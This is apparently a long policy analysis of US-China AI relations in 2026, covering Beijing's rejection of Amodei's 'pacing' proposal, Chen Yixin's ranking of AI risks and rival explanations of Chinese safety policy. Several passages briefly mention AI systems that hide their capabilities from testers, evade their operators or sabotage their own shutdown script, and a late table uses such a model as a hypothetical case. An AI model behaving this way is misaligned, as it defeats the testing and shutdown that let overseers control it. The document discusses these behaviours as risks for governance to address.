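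The US and China also continued to disagree over chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that new American curbs on AI chips were already testing the goodwill.

### "Fear-mongering" and a "Cold War script"

The talks in New York and Washington took place within two weeks of a public argument about whether AI companies should slow down. In June and July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading laboratories had said that safety might require deliberately slowing development, which they called "pacing". Chinese media covered this, but the government did not respond.

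Beijing responded two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on Saturday 12 September. Asked about the calls to slow down, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI. The quotation comes from Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper run by the *People's Daily*. Guo also called for open and inclusive development of AI "for good and for all". In the remarks Qi reported, Guo did not say whether slower development would make AI safer.

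The commerce ministry was blunter, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Stan observed that the ministry had treated a company chief's blog post as if it were White House policy. The essay was odd proof of US intentions, because the American government also rejected a slowdown. Four days before the essay appeared, Bessent had ruled out a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

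The *Global Times* wrote that the essay looked like a "voice of reason" on global safety but was a "Cold War script" with provisions to contain China. It also cited experts to support this view. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leading company wants everyone else to slow down when its lead becomes harder to keep, and predicted that no company would slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called talk of runaway AI a story that investors tell to protect their interests.

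### Why chips decided the answer

Along with a slowdown, Amodei had asked for measures to preserve America's lead in AI. He wrote that the country's ability to slow "will be limited by the lead" its companies hold over authoritarian states, chiefly China. He wanted Washington to bar sales to China of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, stop smuggling, cut off remote access to data centres abroad, and act against "distillation", in which a company trains its model on answers from another company's better model.

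In this plan, the controls let American companies slow down without losing their lead. An American laboratory two years ahead of China can spend one of those years on safety and still be ahead, which it couldn't do with a two-month lead. American companies would slow down by choice, and Chinese ones because they couldn't get the hardware. The *Global Times* and *China Daily* argued that the United States would then use its lead to build a worldwide safety regime, with China excluded from writing the rules.

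That summary is hostile, but a Chinese official could reach it without being paranoid. Xiang Ligang, another of the newspaper's experts, noted that Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation, yet proposed restricting China's chips, computing power and models. Xi had objected in Shanghai to stretching the idea of national security in AI, and the essay came close to doing that.

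In May, however, Gewirtz described Chinese regulators forbidding their own laboratories to buy chips from the American company Nvidia, because they feared that this would give Washington leverage. That weakens the complaint about chips. If Beijing sometimes refuses chips it could buy, its objection to the controls is partly about status and dependence, and a larger quota might not win its support for a slowdown.

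Shortly before the New York talks, the Chinese state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that many people took as a statement of Beijing's conditions for a conversation, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The post called for separating a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and for the United States to prove that any rules bind its own companies, for instance through outside audits. The think tank also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm. This goes further than anything in the September outcomes, though a broadcaster's post does not commit the government to anything.

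### What researchers and advisers think

Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, disagree with some observers who concluded from the official statements that China had rejected all cooperation on safety. They compared the official reaction with coverage in China's technology and business media and with what people in its AI policy community told them.

They found that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China, and barely touched on pacing. They consider this predictable, because anyone who combines a technology proposal with an attack on the Communist Party will get a response to the attack.

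Sheehan and Zhuang found mostly scepticism among the wider group of researchers, companies and advisers, and write that the Chinese technical and policy community is "in no way embracing pacing". Much of the press coverage was factual, tracking which American executives supported pacing. Many sceptics questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. Sheehan and Zhuang note that Americans had raised similar doubts.

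In conversation, though, some influential members of that community said they were increasingly worried about the most advanced models and interested in pacing as one possible response. This evidence is hard to weigh. People who talk to an American think tank are probably more open to cooperation than their colleagues, and their influence can't be checked because none of them is named. But they could hardly have published this view the week the foreign ministry was condemning fear-mongering, so their public silence isn't evidence that they don't hold it.

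A government that rejects a slowdown on principle will refuse every version of it. But sceptics who doubt that a slowdown can be verified might change their minds if shown how to verify one, and those who distrust Amodei might listen to a proposal from someone else, especially if it doesn't include chip controls.

### Whether the refusal contradicts the safety language

Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, noted that on the same weekend as Amodei's essay, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of the dangers AI posed to the country. This raises the question of why a government that issues such warnings would dismiss a proposal to reduce the danger.

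Taken literally, the two positions are compatible. Xi has repeatedly asked for safeguards, but the leadership has not asked anyone to slow AI development in any of its main statements on the technology. When Xi said in Shanghai that safeguards must keep up with the technology, he took its speed as a given.

Safeguards may not be built fast enough, and officials can't tell whether they are keeping up if safety tests can't be trusted. TC260 cast doubt on those tests in the version of its risk framework released on 14 September, the day Guo made his remarks. Xi's formula doesn't cover this situation. Amodei proposes slowing down, and Beijing has not offered an alternative.

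Rejecting a slowdown therefore breaks none of Xi's promises to US presidents, but it shows how much those promises leave out. Guo's use of "fear-mongering" also fits badly with Xi's own mention of loss of control two months earlier. Most likely, Guo was answering an accusation against China and used a standard phrase. Li Yong's view that runaway AI is a story told by investors would directly contradict Xi if it were official, but Li was speaking as an outside expert.

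A better test of Beijing's sincerity would be an offer to slow both countries' AI labs equally, with a way to verify compliance and no new chip controls. Beijing hasn't had to respond to such an offer. Bessent had ruled out a pause, and on 15 September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Each government can cite the other as its reason for continuing AI development.

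Beijing may even be acting against its own interest by rejecting a slowdown. The Center for American Progress suspects the Party believes it has its own labs under control and worries more that an American lab will rush out a dangerous model. If so, the slowdown Chinese officials ridiculed would have applied first to the companies they fear most.

### "AI safety in parallel"

Before the September argument, Sheehan (2026) had proposed a less ambitious course in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He assumes that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach. He argues that each country should make its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other does, and calls this "AI safety in parallel".

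The two governments would still talk, for two purposes. The first is to help each other improve safety, above all by getting better at testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a model's operators. This is delicate because learning to test for an ability can help a developer build it. Sheehan's rule is to share what improves safety far more than capability. By that rule, a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Singer also wants talks about testing, but would withhold any specialist knowledge of fields such as biology and the prompts that make models reveal sensitive data.

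The second purpose is for each side to learn what the other is doing. Without this information, leaders in both capitals will assume their rival has abandoned caution and feel pressure to do the same. Sheehan doesn't ask them to trust each other's promises. An American expert who spends a day discussing a risk with Chinese officials can usually tell whether they have thought seriously about it. That doesn't prove the officials will act, but it helps predict what they might do.

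Sheehan also insists that the two sides must not use the dialogue to trade safety work for chips. He argues that safety work takes years of real effort, and that a government doing it only as a concession would do it badly. He writes that the Americans should walk away if China only wants to bargain.

Sheehan's approach fits the leadership's language better than pacing does. Beijing would adopt testing and human control, which Chinese officials already say they want, without having to admit that China should slow down. The approach could also do some good quickly, since Sheehan judged in May that Chinese laboratories' testing for the gravest risks was nowhere near the American level. But it relies on each country deciding independently that safety is worth the trade-offs. Better tests won't help much if a laboratory skips them because it fears losing the race, and Sheehan accepts that his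 approach "might well prove insufficient".

### Whether the September summit was a wasted chance

Jeffrey Prescott gave the harshest verdict in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. Its headline was that Trump had the chance to address AI safety and "Threw Xi a Party Instead". Prescott wrote that the summit might be remembered as a "fatal blunder" in which Washington, Beijing and the AI industry all "chose ceremony over action".

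Before the AI talks and the summit, the Center for American Progress published five goals for them, so readers can check the charge.

| Goal set before the talks | Result in the published outcomes |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Agreed, without details |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" | None |
| A working group on pacing, with a date | A general dialogue, with another round in November |
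| A declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | None |
| A joint statement by both presidents on loss of control | None |

By this measure the summit achieved one goal on paper and part of another. The comparison is a little unfair, because a think tank's wish list doesn't show what two rivals could settle in a week. In May, Sheehan had "very low expectations" that the two governments would agree even on a hotline, and he wanted them to focus on technical talks about testing. They promised the hotline, but the published terms do not mention testing.

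The missing joint statement is the hardest omission to excuse, because it would have required so little. Xi had already said in Shanghai that AI must stay under human control, and he repeated it to Trump in Shenzhen eight weeks after the Washington summit. He could have asked Trump to sign the same words in Washington, but they don't appear in either government's outcomes as reported by Xinhua and Yonhap.

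## How officials and analysts rank safety, development and Party control

In a signed essay published on 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, explained which of AI's dangers he took most seriously. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, called the essay one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers. The Chinese officials who dismissed Amodei's slowdown later that month did not explain which dangers they took most seriously.

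Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that Chen's ministry runs China's intelligence services and secret police, and that his essay appeared in a magazine of the CAC, the internet regulator. A minister's signed article ranks far below a plenum decision. But Chen lists six numbered dangers of AI and gives examples of each, which Xi has not done in any of his main statements on the technology.

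### Six risks, with political security first

The Chinese finance site JRJ (2026) published all six.

| Chen's order | Danger | Some of his examples | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written rumours, automated fake accounts | "Hostile forces" and people with "ulterior motives" |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | The American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber | Some countries and organisations |
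| 3 | Espionage and leaks | AI tools that gather secrets; the agent OpenClaw | Foreign spies, careless users, insecure software |
| 4 | Unequal access to technology | Export controls, monopolised standards, closed models | Countries with a lead in AI |
| 5 | Disruption of social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear liability | Faulty systems, and laws that lag behind them |
| 6 | A new kind of war | AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Armed forces |

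Chen puts political security first among the risks he discusses. He doesn't claim to rank them by importance, but the order is probably deliberate, since Chinese security doctrine also puts political security first. He writes that China's enemies can use generative AI to produce rumours cheaply and in bulk, threatening the country's political system and ideology. Under the same heading, he notes that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and that daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The State Council wants AI to spread much further, which for Chen also means more people whom a hostile campaign might reach.

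Under most of the headings, Chen describes harm caused by people, usually foreigners. He dwells on AI systems going wrong by themselves only under social governance, where he means biased or unexplained decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. None of the six risks is an AI escaping human control. Martin points out that a day after publishing the essay in its magazine, the CAC released version 3.0 of its risk framework, in which loss of control is a core risk.

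Chen's job probably explains much of the difference. In an earlier article for the same magazine, he called online rumours the most prevalent cyber hazard (Liu, *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*). In September 2025 he named foreign suppression of China's technology industry as the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity (Jiang, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, 2025). In April 2026 he described military AI as a front in great-power rivalry (MLex, *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry*, 2026). The September essay brings these concerns together, so it is a much better guide to the security services' worries than to the full range of Xi's.

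Headlines abroad and in Beijing emphasized different parts of it. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) led with the political risk, Martin led with the American models, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) led with the control system he called for.

### The system Chen wants, and how far he follows Xi

According to China Daily, Chen wants government departments to work together more closely and carry out stronger security reviews. He calls for an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, and for more research into where AI is heading. He also wants faster work on specific laws covering AI research, development, application and oversight.

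The platform is more concrete than anything in the Third Plenum's clause, because engineers can build one and officials can check whether it works. However, Chen doesn't name the department that should run it. The proposed scope of the laws matters more for frontier AI, because a law on research and development could end the exemption for laboratories that don't release their models. Chen may have had a different aim, such as protecting research secrets from spies.

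Chen's remedies also include research into chips and basic software. This addresses his fourth risk, because a country with its own chips is less vulnerable to an embargo, though AI safety specialists would not normally count better Chinese chips as a safety measure.

Chen takes most of his framework from Xi. In the opening, which Caixin (2026) reprinted, he quotes Xi's instruction from the April 2025 study session to advance AI, improve its supervision and keep the initiative in both development and governance. He then sets out eight aspects of Xi's thinking, starting with AI's strategic importance. Under the second, innovation is the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement, in the translation by Cowhig (2026), *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Chen's complaint about countries that restrict technology in the name of national security echoes Xi's Shanghai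 speech, as InternetUA observed.

Chen goes beyond Xi mostly by giving more detail about enemies. Xi spoke in Shanghai of "inherent and secondary risks" without naming a country or product. Chen names two American models but, as Martin notes, doesn't accuse anyone of using them against China. He also gives political security more prominence than Xi does in his speeches on AI. This may be because Xi was addressing foreign leaders in Shanghai, few of whom would have agreed to protect the Chinese Communist Party's ideology.

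### Equal weight, but not for every kind of security

Xi and Chen both rely on a Party rule that officials must pursue development and security together. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative makes this a principle for all countries, which should give the two "equal weight" (*bingzhong*). Domestic texts usually use the verb *tongchou*, to plan or coordinate as a whole. Neither term specifies what an official should do when a measure that makes AI safer also makes it slower or more expensive.

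The State Council's white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025) describes the relationship between development and security as a "dynamic balance". But its headings also rank priorities within security, and one calls for putting political security first. In the chapter on what security work should protect, the first heading covers the Party's ruling position and the socialist system, and the fifth and last covers safe and reliable "emerging fields". An official could therefore give security as a whole the same weight as development and still spend most of the security budget on threats to the Party.

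Zou Xuegeng (2026), a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described in the *Guangming Daily* how the principle of giving equal weight to development and security works in court. The Supreme People's Court included it among the guiding ideas of an opinion on AI disputes issued on 7 September 2026. Judges should generally apply the fault principle, under which a company pays for harm only if it did something wrong. They should consider how the product was used and how autonomous and transparent it was. If a chatbot defames someone, for instance, the provider becomes liable if it doesn't act promptly once the victim complains.

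That compromise gives victims a remedy and spares a start-up from ruin over one bad answer that it could not have foreseen. Zou argues that courts would leave deepfakes unrestrained if they considered only development, and would cripple customer-service bots and office assistants if they considered only security. He expects the balance to need constant adjustment as cases accumulate.

The method works for harms that are frequent and small enough to learn from, but it works badly for catastrophes because judges can't refine a rule through a series of disasters. The fault principle also gives a careful company little reason to go beyond the precautions customary in its industry, which may be far too weak for the most dangerous abilities.

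Chinese policy advisers have a saying that gives development even more weight: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Singer and Sheehan found it in the title of an analysis of China's generative AI rules by Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar of AI. The argument is that a technologically weak country can't defend itself and will depend on rivals who can cut off its supplies. By this reasoning, a rule that delays a Chinese model by six months weakens the country's security as well as costing money.

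Chen reasoned similarly in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, an essay on ten years of Xi's security doctrine, where he called for greater technological self-reliance and better defences against sanctions. The saying has some force against people who would regulate AI without considering the downsides. But it can justify almost any acceleration, since the people who use it rarely ask whether a particular development creates a greater danger than it removes.

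### When Beijing tightens its grip

The doctrine may leave the balance open, but Singer and Sheehan argue that China's view of its own strength decides it. Leaders relax the rules and use AI for growth when they feel technologically weak, and reassert control when they feel strong. The state of the economy matters too, because strict rules are easier to accept in good years.

| Era | China's view of its AI | Economy | Policy |
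|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, but able to catch up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Level with America, or ahead in some fields | Growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | Binding rules and large fines |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022 | Softer rules, more say for economic planners |
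| Crossroads, from early 2025 | At the frontier after DeepSeek | Weak | New controls alongside a push to spread AI |

In 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy, and Chinese start-ups received 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI, up from 11 percent in 2016. Leaders thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as facial recognition, and expected state planning to work as it had for 5G networks.

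By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the global market for facial recognition, and leaders concluded that strict regulation would not hold the industry back. They stopped Ant Group's stock-market listing, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in America. They also wiped out a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. The CAC, until then marginal in AI policy, wrote binding rules on algorithms and deepfakes.

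The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence. The United States had just restricted sales of advanced chips to China, crowds were protesting against pandemic lockdowns, and by the following June youth unemployment had reached 21.3 percent. The CAC weakened its draft rules on generative AI. The NDRC, the planning ministry, signed the final version second, after the CAC, and the order of signatures is a rough measure of influence in China's bureaucracy.

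DeepSeek's success in January 2025 restored confidence in the technology but did not improve the wider economy. Singer and Sheehan believed this was the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and the economy had moved in opposite directions, which made policy harder to predict. Officials reportedly began to screen DeepSeek's investors, and some of its staff surrendered their passports, even as local governments rushed to use the company's models. Singer and Sheehan expected more control if the economy improved.

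The account explains the turns of 2020 and 2022 well. It explains the Go-Go Era less well, because leaders imposed few rules then even though growth was healthy. Confidence in the technology seems to have mattered more than the economy in that period, or perhaps officials had not yet worked out what to regulate, as Singer and Sheehan partly acknowledge. Two clear turns are also limited evidence for a general pattern.

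"Control" in this account mostly means the Party's power over information, companies and people. Taking an engineer's passport may stop secrets from leaving China, but it doesn't make a model easier to switch off. So even if a forecast of tighter Party control proved correct, that would not show that officials were about to test models for loss of human control.

### What 2026 does to the theory

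Both conditions of the Crossroads Era persisted into 2026. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, which Sheehan wrote that spring, describes an economy with booming high-tech exports but weak growth in wages and consumption. Chinese models kept improving, and in July Moonshot's Kimi K3 brought them closer to the frontier.

Policy was also mixed. The State Council promised comprehensive AI legislation, and TC260 started work on standards for agents. Meanwhile, the Supreme People's Court chose the fault principle, and the AI Plus adoption targets stayed in place. A commentary by Jin Guanping (2026) praised local "sandboxes", where companies may test new products on a limited scale while regulators tolerate some mistakes. Because Singer and Sheehan had predicted uncertainty, these mixed results can't refute their prediction or do much to confirm it.

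Weak job prospects have made officials want new rules. The theory needs changing to account for this, because it implies that a weak economy will make them relax the rules. In 2024 Sheehan asked about a dozen people in China's AI policy community to rank seven risks over the coming decade, and they ranked AI's effect on employment sixth. In early 2026 it ranked second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of everything else.

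Several of these insiders traced the change to Wuhan, where a taxi company complained in June 2024 that robotaxis were "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. A robotaxi then hit a pedestrian, and the argument spread across Chinese social media. Official thinking also shifted between versions of TC260's risk framework. The 2024 version refers blandly to changing views on employment, while the 2025 version warns of a significant fall in demand for traditional labour. In Beijing, an arbitrator ruled that a company can't lawfully dismiss someone merely because AI can now do the job, and the city's labour bureau publicised the case.

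The agencies have partly swapped roles. After ChatGPT's release, Sheehan writes, the leadership decided not to leave AI mainly to the CAC, a content regulator, and assigned the NDRC to coordinate policy. The CAC became friendlier to companies. The NDRC, which is responsible for growth, is now reportedly more worried about jobs, though Sheehan warns that some of this is rumour. Under a revised theory, officials would respond to a weak economy by loosening rules that hold companies back and tightening rules that keep workers calm.

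### A fear of catastrophe at the top

Singer and Sheehan's theory is about when Beijing tightens control, but analysts also disagree about why the leadership wants AI safety. Some believe that top leaders now fear a catastrophe. *The Economist* raised the possibility in 2024, Singer found Xi's words to the Politburo in 2025 more direct than before, and MIRI interprets the Shanghai speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. They think the leaders have learned from scientists such as Andrew Yao, and that institutions will follow.

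The strongest evidence is the trend in official statements. In 2024 the Central Committee placed AI beside biosafety and disaster relief, in 2025 Xi asked for warning and emergency systems, and in 2026 he explicitly mentioned loss of control. Two days later, Xinhua published a commentary on the dangers of a technology that escapes control and harms human welfare. On 1 December 2026 the *People's Daily* ran an article by Zhang Hongshi (2026), head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, that listed "system loss of control" among AI's risks. He proposed close monitoring of high-risk systems from training to retirement, with records for auditors and a person able to intervene. Zhang is a provincial scholar and the article is signed, so it is mainly useful as evidence that the vocabulary is spreading.

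Chinese discussions of AI risk often use alarming language but describe more ordinary harms. The Xinhua commentators illustrated the dangers of machines that "think for themselves" with biased algorithms, information bubbles and the abuse of personal data. Chen left loss of control off his list. In Sheehan's ranking exercise, catastrophic risk finished far behind jobs and misinformation in 2026. The participants were few and not scientifically sampled, but they advise on regulation.

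Some of this may reflect different expectations about AI's future. In interviews for Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Sheehan described Xi's view of AI as an "across-the-board enabler" of industries. He said Americans, unlike China's political leaders, tend to interpret each new result as a sign that AGI is approaching. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists expect human-level AI to need experience of the physical world through robots, and doubt that software will suddenly improve itself. An official who shares these expectations may take loss of control seriously and still think there is plenty of time.

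China's AI labs may be moving faster than its officials. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal. He also said Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers that can build on American work on alignment and security. If he is right, they have less reason to do such work themselves, and a government afraid of catastrophe would need to push them to do it.

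A leadership with this fear would probably require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, including models used only internally, and to report alarming results. It would also sometimes hold back a leading Chinese model, even if the model's political answers were faultless.

### Safety as a condition of speed

Most Chinese authors who write about policy for officials and industry instead regard safety as part of what lets AI develop quickly and for long. CAICT (2026), the state think tank that tests models, wrote in a report on AI safety governance that industry can grow sustainably only with a "safety core" inside the "development flywheel". Zhang Hongshi calls safety an important precondition of high-quality development. The Xinhua commentators insist that making AI trustworthy doesn't mean putting it in shackles, and quote Xi's image of a fine horse that runs both fast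 and steadily. Yao (2025) writes in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* that the aim is to seize the opportunities of rapid progress and guard against unchecked development.

This reasoning makes sense, because a hospital won't rely on a model that invents symptoms, and banks need to know who pays when an automated decision goes wrong. Labels, standards and clear liability can therefore increase sales. The same reasoning explains much of the record, including AI Plus, the softened 2023 rules, the sandboxes and Beijing's rejection of a slowdown.

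Economic motives don't explain everything. China's leaders accepted heavy economic losses for the sake of control when they destroyed the tutoring industry. Restrictions on DeepSeek's staff probably made it harder for the company to recruit. And Xi was probably not trying to reassure customers when he demanded in Shanghai that safeguards keep pace with a technology advancing at "a staggering speed".

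Valuing safety for the sake of development can also miss dangers that don't affect ordinary use. Companies have commercial reasons to fix everyday faults because these annoy users. They have no such reason to fix a model that behaves perfectly in ordinary use but hides its capabilities from testers, until something terrible happens. If Chinese leaders value safety chiefly for the sake of development, they will probably regulate products before laboratories and write rules first for sectors such as medicine and finance. They will also soften rules that start to slow Chinese companies down, as they did in 2023.

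### Safety as the protection of Party rule

European Values, a Czech think tank, holds that "AI safety" in China refers to regime security, political stability and socialist values rather than the protection of users. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary on Chen's essay in the French journal *Le Grand Continent*, makes the more measured argument that the Party worries most about what AI could do to its control of the political process.

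Chen's list and the white paper's instruction to put political security first both support this view. The tests that chatbots must pass before release also support it, since they cover political content but so far do not cover loss of control. Fear of unrest also helps explain why a dispute about taxis in Wuhan could change national thinking about jobs.

The Czech version is wrong as a definition, though. The Supreme People's Court has told judges to protect people whose face or voice is copied without consent, and the emergency plan lists AI safety alongside earthquakes and animal diseases. The Third Plenum Decision also has a separate clause for generative AI. TC260 describes models that sabotage their own shutdown script, which it would hardly need to do if it cared only about censorship.

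Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot answers one user at a time, so a forbidden remark about Tiananmen reaches a single person, whereas a social media post can reach millions. That may be one reason regulators grew more relaxed about chatbots after 2023.

If officials put Party rule first, they will act fastest against foreign models, data leaks and AI-made political rumours. They will also resist any international inspection that lets outsiders into Chinese laboratories. When skilled testers are scarce, officials will have them check for political content before deception or sabotage.

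### Where the readings meet and where they part

The same leader can hold all three views. The Party wants to keep control of society, so it has reason to fear AI that nobody controls, and a disaster caused by AI would damage both growth and public trust. Chen puts political security first, but he also asks for healthy development and wants an early-warning platform that could serve any of these purposes.

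Cyberattacks are the clearest case in which safety, development and Party control all call for the same response. A model that can break into a power grid endangers lives, industry and the Party's authority, so officials can act against it without ranking the three. Chen's warning about Mythos, the state's advice on OpenClaw and the limits on Kimi's hacking abilities all fit that pattern. The same should be true of models that can help make biological weapons.

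Other cases would force a choice. These are hypothetical, and the answers are inferences from each view.

| Case | Catastrophe is the main fear | Safety serves development | Party rule comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives approved political answers but hides abilities from testers | Hold it back | Release it unless customers are likely to suffer | Release it |
| A laboratory keeps a very powerful model for its own use | Compulsory tests and reports | No new duties | Guard its secrets and watch its staff |
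| A weak, harmless model criticises the Party | Low priority | Have the company fix it quickly | Block it |
| An open model is popular abroad, but anyone can remove its safeguards | Restrict downloads | Keep it open | Keep it open abroad and police its use at home |
| An agent could replace millions of office workers | Low priority, unless it is hard to control | Spread it and retrain the workers | Slow the layoffs |

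The record so far is closest to the middle column for most products, and to the last column where politics or unrest is involved. Fear of catastrophe has changed what leaders and TC260 say more than what companies must do. That fear could still shape policy faster than this record suggests, because Sheehan's interview implies that the leaders are not committed to any view of AGI and may respond to new evidence.

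The model in the top row would be the most informative case. Regulators can already delay a public release, and this model would give no political answers for them to object to. If they stopped a leading Chinese company from launching such a model while its American rivals released theirs, neither the goal of economic growth nor the goal of censorship would explain the decision well.
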